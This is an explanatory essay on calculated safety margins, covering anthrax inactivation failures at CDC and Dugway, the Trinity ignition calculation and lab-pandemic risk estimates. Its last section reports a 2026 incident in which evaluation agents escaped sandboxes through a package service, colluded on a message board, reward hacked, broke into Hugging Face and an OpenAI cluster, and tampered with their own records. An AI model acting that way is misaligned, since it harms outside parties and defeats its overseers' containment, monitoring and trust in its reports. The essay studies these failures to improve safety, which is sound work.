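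The scientists put some of the treated material on plates, saw no growth after 24 hours, and began moving the samples to less protected laboratories. One scientist meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away but had trouble opening the steriliser door, so the plates went back into the incubator. A week later, on 13 June, a colleague came to dispose of them and found anthrax growing. CDC concluded that if the door had opened, "the event would not have been discovered".

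The staff had checked for growth too early, using a test that nobody had shown could detect surviving anthrax. Damaged bacteria can grow slowly, and chemicals left over from the treatment may have slowed their growth further. The colleagues who supplied the method had recommended waiting 48 hours, but CDC was not sure even that would have been long enough.

The transferred samples had been treated for much longer than the material on the plate that grew, so the growth did not prove that they were alive. CDC later gave 50,000 spores the longer treatment, and four colonies grew, so the treatment had killed more than 99.99% of the spores but had not made the sample sterile. CDC judged it extremely unlikely, though not impossible, that anyone had been exposed to live anthrax.

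The CDC first announced that as many as 75 staff might have been exposed (Min, 2014, *As many as 75 scientists exposed to anthrax bacteria, CDC says*). It later narrowed its concern to a smaller group, including 29 people who might have inhaled spores, according to *CDC scales back risk group in anthrax lab breach* from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. Working out who had been near the samples took time, partly because staff often followed one another through locked doors without swiping their own cards.

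CDC could have used a harmless strain, in which case the same mistakes would have put nobody at risk. The supervisor had asked for a virulent strain in case a harmless one gave different readings, but the manufacturer said the instrument could not tell strains of the same species apart.

### Dugway's death certificates

Between 2004 and 2015, Dugway produced 86 lots of irradiated anthrax, which other laboratories used to develop defences against biological weapons. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), staff tested each lot, found no growth and issued a "death certificate".

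On 22 May 2015 a company told CDC that it had found live spores in a sample from Dugway. Dugway still had material from 33 of the 86 lots. It retested those 33 with a method CDC had just developed and found live spores in 17.

The known extent of the problem grew for months. On 31 May, the U.S. government's *Information Sharing on Inadvertent Shipment of Live Bacillus anthracis (anthrax) to Labs* (2015) told the World Health Organization only that samples had gone to several states and overseas. The Washington Times (2015) reported that by 11 June, live anthrax had been found in 11 of the first 26 Dugway lots tested. At the end of June, *GAO Discovers More Problems at Military Labs Beyond Anthrax Fiasco* (2015) listed 19 affected states.

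On 23 July the Defense Department published its review, which found that Dugway had sent live samples to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries. CDC said the same day that those laboratories had passed samples on to another 97, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. At a congressional hearing on 28 July, witnesses put the number of laboratories that had received samples this way at 106, for a total of 192 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program*, 2016). By December the Army counted 194 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries.

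Most of the late growth came from recipients sharing samples. Dugway's own shipments had gone to 20 states and the District of Columbia, and other laboratories then spread the material to the rest of the country. Because the samples counted as dead, the rules for tracking live anthrax did not apply to them. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some laboratories kept no record of where such material went. The Defense Department needed several months to trace it all, and GAO counted 575 shipments.

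Even 194 may be too low, because the Army reached that figure by tracing the 17 lots that tested positive, and Dugway had nothing left to test from 53 others. If those lots failed at the same rate as the ones Dugway could test, about 27 of them also contained live spores. Like Anthropic's later search of its old evaluation records, this review could find only failures that had left something to examine.

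Thirty-one people took preventive treatment after the discovery. The Army credited safeguards with keeping the shipments from becoming a threat, but many recipients had no reason to handle the samples as live anthrax. A better explanation is that the samples held very few spores, suspended in liquid, and that anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. By contrast, incompletely killed samples of the contagious SARS virus infected two researchers in China in 2004, according to GAO. The researchers passed the disease to others, and one person died.

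### What a clean test can show

Dugway tested only 5% of each sample, the smallest share used by any of the Defense Department's four anthrax laboratories. Suppose a vial contains ten live spores, mixed evenly through the liquid. Each has a 95% chance of being outside the tested portion. The chance that all ten are outside it is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The test will therefore find nothing 60% of the time, even if it can detect a single spore. The table gives the chance of a clean result for different numbers of survivors. The third column assumes that each survivor has a 50% chance of recovering quickly enough to grow during the test.

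| Live spores in the vial | Test 5% | Test 5%, with slow recovery | Test 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% | almost 0% |

Even with perfect detection, finding no live spores in 5% of a vial's contents rules out only 59 or more survivors with 95% confidence. The result is good evidence that the vial does not contain hundreds of live spores, but it barely distinguishes a vial with one live spore from a vial with none. Dugway's death certificates stated that the vials contained no live spores.

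Dugway also had evidence that its treatment was unreliable. When a lot failed the test, staff gave it more radiation and tested it again until it passed. Daniel Sosin of CDC told the hearing that these repeated failures should have shown that the safety margin was too small. In the example above, if every vial held ten survivors, about 40% would fail the test and 60% would pass with ten live spores. The failures were therefore a sign that the lots that passed might also contain live spores. According to GAO, despite these failures, Dugway did not review its methods until the shipments were discovered.

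Large batches made the problem worse. A treatment that spares one spore in a million will usually sterilise a batch of 100,000, but it will leave about ten survivors in a batch of ten million. The Defense Department's laboratories routinely treated more spores than the experiments behind their radiation doses had covered. Dugway produced the largest quantities and tested the smallest share. The other three laboratories still had 63 lots, and all of them tested negative for live spores.

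Testing too small a sample may not explain the whole failure. Dugway tested its lots soon after irradiation, when damaged spores may have needed longer to start growing. The Army also considered whether spores had repaired themselves in storage, since some lots that tested positive were up to ten years old. In either case, waiting longer would have helped more than testing a larger share. Investigators could not tell how much each factor contributed, or whether the new CDC method would have detected the surviving spores at the time.

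The rules exempted anthrax from controls only if every spore was dead. The Army objected that nobody can guarantee this without testing the entire batch, which leaves nothing to use. It proposed exempting amounts too small to infect anyone. Laboratories could check such a limit with a known margin of error, but they cannot show that no live spores remain. The limit would protect only against accidental infection, however. At the hearing, Representative Morgan Griffith worried that someone could have grown more anthrax from the live samples, which a limit on the starting amount would not prevent.

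### Why earlier warnings did not spread

Recipients had previously found live anthrax in samples from both organisations that were supposed to be dead. In 2006 the CDC laboratory responsible for the 2014 incident sent anthrax DNA to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which tested the vials and found live bacteria. The CDC laboratory tightened its procedures for DNA samples but had no equivalent procedure for protein extracts, the type of sample involved in 2014.

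In 2007 a research facility found live anthrax in a shipment that Dugway had certified as dead. Government investigators discovered that Dugway's own test had shown live anthrax and that staff had ignored the result. They sent Dugway a violation letter but imposed no fine, because fining a federal laboratory would only have moved money within the government. Christian Hassell, the defence official responsible for chemical and biological defence, implied at the hearing that the case had been reported no higher than Dugway's immediate command.

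The 2014 incident was another chance to find the problem. Hassell said the Defense Department had not told its laboratories to check their own methods after that incident, and he could not explain why. The military laboratories reported through four separate chains of command and used different procedures. CDC also helps regulate other laboratories' work with dangerous pathogens, and Sosin conceded that its regulators should have examined methods for killing pathogens more closely.

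Poor records also hid the pattern. Federal regulators told GAO of 10 incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill dangerous organisms. GAO found 11 more in the regulators' own database. The reporting form had no category for such failures. In one of the 21 cases, a university skipped testing because its staff had carried out the killing step "thousands of times" without trouble, and they did not notice that the heating equipment had failed.

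Testing by the recipient is an independent second safeguard, but a certificate stating that the anthrax is dead discourages recipients from testing it. The company that raised the alarm in 2015 had received its sample without a certificate, as part of a blind trial to see whether laboratories could detect anthrax.

Investigators disagreed about how well Dugway's staff had worked. According to Inside Defense, the Defense Department's July review found that staff appeared to have followed their own procedures, and it blamed the procedures. In December the Army described a culture of complacency going back to at least 2008 and said some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced documents used to certify that samples were dead. It recommended considering action against 12 people but could not say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments. Even careful staff could have missed surviving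 spores by testing only 5% of a sample. But if managers had investigated the failures in 2007, they might have stopped the shipments eight years earlier.

### What changed afterwards

In July 2014 CDC temporarily banned biological material from leaving its high-containment laboratories and began requiring written proof that organisms were dead before a transfer. That December its staff mixed up two sets of Ebola samples and sent the live ones to a less protected laboratory. Nobody was infected. A reliable killing method would not have prevented this, because staff sent the wrong samples.

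The Defense Department halted shipments of killed anthrax in 2015, and in August CDC suspended Dugway's permission to work with any of the most dangerous pathogens. In January 2016 federal regulators proposed requiring laboratories to use validated killing methods. GAO warned that the proposal did not define how to validate a method. Existing guidance accepted a published method if a laboratory followed it exactly, but experts consulted by GAO wanted each laboratory to show that the method worked in its own facility.

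GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) found that the Defense Department had made progress on the Army's 35 recommendations but still needed to improve its management of the programme. Hassell told the 2015 hearing that the department was also reconsidering the death certificate because it "may send the wrong message".

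## Calculated safety margins: atmospheric ignition and laboratory pandemics

Dugway could have learned more about its anthrax by testing a larger share of each vial. Some dangers can't be checked this way, because a test that revealed the danger would also cause the disaster. Nobody can safely explode a bomb to find out whether it will ignite the atmosphere, or release an engineered virus to find out whether it will start a pandemic. The bound has to come from a calculation, and someone has to decide how far to trust the calculation.

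### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Physicists on the American wartime bomb project worried that an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion heated the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk it (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

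*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of Trinity, the first atomic test, credits the physicist Emil Konopinski with showing that the test could not ignite the atmosphere. The public version of the calculation is a Los Alamos report he wrote with Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller in August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so it may differ from the wartime reasoning.

They compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to the hot air with the rate at which fast electrons would lose energy by giving off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In the harsher of two versions, they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react. This made nitrogen about sixteen times as reactive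 as it had ever been in experiments that fired neutrons or alpha particles at it.

Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But their ratio, which the physicists called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter. At somewhat over 100 billion degrees it was only about 1.6, which they described as disquieting.

That margin would have been thin on its own, but no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres, because particles from the reactions would escape a smaller one before passing on their energy. Heating the nuclei in that much air would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Even if a much larger bomb heated a large enough region, the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and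 carry off still more energy, which would quench the reaction.

The report ended with reservations. The quenching argument applied to a simple, flat burning front, and a more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. Even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres could cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. The physicists wanted further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

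The Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, consistent with the calculated bound. Enrico Fermi had jokingly taken bets beforehand on whether the bomb would destroy the world, and James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire because the flash lasted longer than he expected. According to Time, Hans Bethe, another physicist from the project, later told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore calculated that no explosion could ignite either one. Igniting the oceans would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and water with twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, as seawater contains.

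The world's survival is weak evidence that the first test was safe, since nobody would be alive to record the other outcome. Better evidence came later, when bomb designers found how hard it was to start a large fusion reaction even in fuel chosen for the purpose. The 1946 calculation was also well designed, because it left a margin even after exaggerating the most uncertain input, and its argument about the size of the heated region did not depend on how reactive nitrogen was. Still, Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

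### Fallout from Trinity

The bomb project took much less care over radioactive fallout, which was far more likely to hurt someone. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had warned in 1940 that wind would spread radioactive material from an atomic bomb, and two physicists on the project repeated the warning in June 1945. One of them, Joseph Hirschfelder, recalled that very few people believed them. Less than a month before the test, the project's chief doctor, Stafford Warren, persuaded its head, General Leslie Groves, to set up a team to track the fallout.

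The test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Its yield of about 24,800 tons was well within the scientists' guesses, which ranged from 300 to 45,000 tons. But the cloud carried up hundreds of tons of soil and rose much higher than they had predicted, as Castle Bravo's would nine years later. The heaviest known fallout landed about 20 miles to the north-east, where the dose at ground level was 139 rad over two weeks, similar to the dose at Rongelap. Cattle there suffered burns and lost hair. In the town of Carrizozo, 35 miles from the explosion, the radiation went off the scale of the monitoring team's meter. The team considered evacuating the town, but the cloud soon passed.

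Radiation exceeded the limits the project had set beforehand, but its staff evacuated nobody and told the public that an ammunition store had exploded. In 2020 the US National Cancer Institute estimated from poor data that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers.

The project was under pressure to go ahead despite weather that was not ideal. President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam, and a delay would have sent him into the first day of talks without knowing whether the bomb worked, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*. After the test, Groves concluded that a future test of that size needed a site with nobody living within 150 miles.

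Ignition was also easier to bound. The physicists could exaggerate the reactivity of nitrogen and still find that the air would not burn, so the exaggeration did not force them to change their plans. With equally pessimistic assumptions about the cloud and the wind, they would have found that people were in danger, and the project would have had to move those people, wait or find another site.

### Two estimates of a laboratory pandemic

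In 2012 two research groups reported that they had adapted a bird flu virus to spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one of the groups, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. Supporters thought the work would help governments prepare for a natural pandemic, while critics feared that an infected laboratory worker could start one.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) used accident records to estimate the risk of a laboratory starting a pandemic. American laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory each year. In models, the chance that one infection would spread out of control ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying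 the two gives each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year.

They put the resulting deaths at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. The lower figure seems to be a slip. They assumed that at least 24% of a world population of 7 billion would catch the virus and that at least 1% of those infected would die, which gives a minimum of about 17 million deaths. Their estimate of at least 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year is also consistent with 17 million rather than 2 million.

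Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), started from the same accident records and concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is about 40 million times lower. The table breaks down the difference.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses (there were none, so he used "less than one") | 4 | accident records |
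| Ten people with access, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | staff numbers |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | assumption |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | 65% effective in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | 80% effective in studies |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | assumption, citing studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | one contact at most, instead of about 100 |
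| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | assumption |

Most of the gap comes from three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s. Without them, Fouchier's figure would be about once in 330,000 years.

#### The replies

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. If nobody has seen an event in *n* laboratory-years, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, so Fouchier's 1/*n* was not an upper bound. He had also excluded bacterial infections from the count but kept the laboratory-years spent working on bacteria. Many of the workers in the accident records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment, so dividing by the benefits of these measures counted them twice. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times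 less infectious, not 100 times.

Fouchier multiplied his factors as if the barriers worked independently. But drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Together they cut the risk 500-fold by his figures, but if one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, they can cut it at most tenfold, however well they work in the other nine cases. Fouchier argued that electronic monitoring made an unnoticed exposure unlikely, but Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review that had found no direct cause for most laboratory infections.

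Fouchier's barriers all protected people in his own laboratory. In 2014, CDC staff sent out live anthrax, Ebola virus and a flu sample contaminated with a dangerous strain, each time believing the material was safer than it was. People who received such samples would have had no special vaccine, drugs or quarantine. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, answered that nobody had caught anything in these incidents, so he did not see how they affected his figures. But the incidents showed that dangerous material could be sent out of a laboratory by mistake, a pathway his calculation had left out.

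If a virus adapted to ferrets spreads poorly in people, the experiment is less dangerous, but it is also a poorer guide to which natural viruses could cause a pandemic, and identifying those viruses was one of the main reasons for doing it. Fouchier compared ferrets to laboratory mice, which scientists use to learn about basic biology even though they need to check the results before applying them to people.

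His stronger argument was that no laboratory infection had occurred in a decade of flu transmission studies, but that record is too short to settle much. He counted just over a handful of laboratories doing this work with bird flu. If six laboratories worked for ten years, each with a 0.2% yearly chance of an infection, there would be an 89% chance of no infections at all.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. None of their four infections involved a virus, and their figures for onward spread came from models. They acknowledged that most of this research is done in laboratories with better protection than those in the accident records. The risk from a laboratory like Fouchier's is therefore probably lower than they calculated, but nothing in the records supports a figure close to his. In April 2015 Fouchier accepted that the factor of ten was an assumption that needed more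 analysis, that some of the viruses had no vaccine, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from stealing a virus.

The US government had paused new funding for such experiments in October 2014. It lifted the pause in December 2017 after adopting a framework for reviewing them, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The scientific dispute "was never resolved", according to the editorial *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, which was written after the COVID-19 pandemic had revived the dispute.

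### When the argument may be wrong

Lipsitch and Inglesby called Fouchier's estimate a prime candidate for the correction that Ord and colleagues had proposed for very small calculated risks. The correction adds the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk of disaster if it is. If both are one in a thousand, a reported risk of one in a billion becomes about one in a million, and lowering the reported figure further would make no real difference. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned such probabilities when speaking about the dangers of particle physics experiments.

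Fouchier's figure of once in 33 billion years is a yearly risk of about 3 in 100 billion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his argument is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the risk is the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, one in 10,000 a year. The overall risk is then about one in a million a year, more than 30,000 times his estimate.

#### Are the other two numbers just guesses?

One objection is that the correction replaces a careful calculation with two guesses. The table shows how much those guesses change the estimate when the expert's figure is one in a billion.

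| Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 990 million |

The answers differ by a factor of almost a million, which supports the objection that the formula cannot produce a reliable figure from guesses. It is much more useful for showing that a figure is too low. The total stays close to one in a billion only in the bottom right corner, where the argument is almost certainly sound and disaster is very unlikely even if the argument is flawed. Anyone who relies on the expert's figure is making both claims, usually without defending either.

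Ord and colleagues applied the formula this way to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept a risk of 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no evidence that would justify such a low number.

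The chance of a flaw is the easier of the two numbers to estimate. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, and one check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results. Longer arguments are more likely to contain mistakes. A safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, at Brookhaven in New York, had about 30 steps. Even if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the whole argument would be about 0.3%.

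But a flawed argument can still reach a safe conclusion. The Brookhaven accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could not have observed any other outcome. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original bound of two in a billion. The error in Lipsitch and Inglesby's death toll also did not change their main conclusion.

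If the argument fails, the danger has to be judged from whatever else is known about it. Anyone who distrusts Fouchier's factors can use the accident record for laboratory infections instead. The physicists who considered atmospheric ignition before Trinity had no such record, but they could look for other reasons why air should not burn.

Critics also say that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for the pencil to do this, so refusing to drop it is just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out. Their method might be mistaken, but they show that it would still matter. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the expert's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% still raises the total risk to about one in 10 million.

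The most practical way to reduce the second term is to add an argument that does not rely on the original one. In 2008 Mangano and Steven Giddings did this for the black holes that the Large Hadron Collider might produce. They argued that these should decay almost at once. Any that lasted would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that the Earth captured without harm. If both arguments were wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought the three arguments together were much stronger than any one of them, but still wanted an estimate of the chance that the whole case was wrong.

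## OpenAI's cyber evaluation and the intrusion at Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in while it was happening. By the time the company realised its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had shut them out.

Most of the public evidence comes from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The same day, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes how the agents worked together.

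### The test and its boundary

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden flag.

The agents ran on two models. One was a research model that OpenAI had built only for internal use and had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model of comparable scale. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the research model.

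OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products, as is standard in such tests. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's public coding agents to stay within bounds, and without the second model that can review those agents' riskier actions. OpenAI had software that could read a model's written reasoning and flag misconduct, but did not use it on these evaluations. Only the sandbox and some general network monitoring were left to protect outsiders.

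Each run had its own container, a walled-off software environment with no direct internet connection. OpenAI left one opening because agents often need to install software. They could reach JFrog's Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its internal network, which downloaded software from the internet and kept copies for the agents. Many runs used the same installation of Artifactory, and until July they also shared a login.

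OpenAI (2026) called the sandbox a "highly isolated environment" in its first public statement about the intrusion, on 21 July, and later added that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox beforehand.

### From the first misuse to detection

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in Artifactory and, by 26 May, reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed both around 26 May |
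| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory and scanned the research network | Investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it went down | Found the compromise on 5 July and rebuilt the service |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access on 8 July | Resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the intrusion |
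| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, then linked its agents to the intrusion |

The misuse began in training, with tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files that it could not open. It tried to get online through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone else had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared login let them write files, so they did not have to break into anything.

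The network scanning alert on 27 June was the clearest chance to stop the agents. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Scanning is normal in a hacking test, which may have made the alert look less serious than it was.

OpenAI found the compromise in July partly because the agents had crashed Artifactory. While restoring the service, staff discovered an unauthorised administrator account. They blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, removed the shared login from new runs and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They also did not know what their colleagues had seen in late May.

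Once back online, the agents took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. Modal's technology chief said in Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of source code. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

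Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's internal network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Later that day, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

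On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found an OpenAI server name. Hugging Face would probably have traced the intrusion to OpenAI eventually, but OpenAI's monitoring caught the agents only because they had also attacked OpenAI.

### The assumptions that failed

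#### Artifactory was a safe exception

On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to connect directly to the internet, but the agent then got there through Artifactory. A service that can fetch things from the internet for an agent gives the agent a route to the internet, even if the service's owner intends it only for installing software.

With this pathway open, the sandbox was secure only if the agents could not find a usable flaw in Artifactory. Its security therefore depended on the agents' skill at exploiting flaws, which OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure. OpenAI's earlier validation of the sandbox could not show that it would contain the agents, because a more capable model might find a way out that earlier testers had missed.

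#### The runs were separate

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents shared Artifactory, where they could see traces of one another's activity. In July they again used it as a message board. Three hours after the first post, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated there by 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

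Sharing changes the size of the source. Suppose 20,000 agents work separately and each has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. On average, two will escape. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

If the agents can communicate, every agent that reads about that one discovery can use it. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents that week, and some ran for days.

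The agents also passed on unfinished work. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and sent its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then assigned work to hundreds of agents. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but would give the group useful information. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall, because the agents also hindered one another.

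Their decisions about whether to break the rules were not independent either. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent paused because it thought it should not harm a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part. An evaluator who relied on how often a lone agent misbehaves would have badly underestimated how many would misbehave together. Ron Fouchier's estimate of pandemic risk was too low for a similar reason, because he multiplied the effects of safeguards that could fail together.

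Later runs were not isolated from earlier ones either. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board existed, so wiping the board did not remove what the model had learned from it. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access.

#### The tasks could be solved

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw, though some of the 198 tasks may just be very hard.

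An agent with an impossible task and a lot of time to reason keeps looking for other ways to pass. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning time than its public products allow, to see the most they could do. This made the test more thorough, but it also made an escape more likely. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

The agents became interested in Hugging Face because they misunderstood how the test was scored. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have just submitted the flags. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn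 how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. Even someone who knew every task in the test would have had little reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face.

#### Fixing one flaw restored the boundary

The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began around 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Just after midnight, agents were on the internet again. They had exploited a different flaw in Artifactory, one that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about.

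OpenAI's repair would have been enough if agents could have found no other flaw, but the evidence already suggested that they could. By early July, agents had used one weakness in Artifactory to reach the internet and another to take control of the service, and the models were just as capable after the rebuild as before. Dugway's staff made a similar mistake when they irradiated failed lots of anthrax again without asking what the failures implied about their method. OpenAI could have waited to resume the evaluations until agents no longer had access to Artifactory. It removed the service from this research environment after the July intrusion.

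### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the last week. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. They had six days at the company, over three visits. The research model was no longer available, so they could not run experiments on it.

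OpenAI could remove non-public information from the findings of Wijk and colleagues, who state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

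The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was far too much for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

The counts of agents are more reliable than the explanations of why they acted, which rest more heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries. The investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, though the investigators found only small-scale cases.

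### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI attributes the intrusion to four patterns in the models' behaviour. The models looked for unintended ways to score well (reward hacking), kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents became increasingly likely to probe systems outside their task.

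OpenAI also calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The sequence was unusual, but its main elements had occurred before. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and they had reached the internet and taken control of Artifactory before the evaluations resumed.

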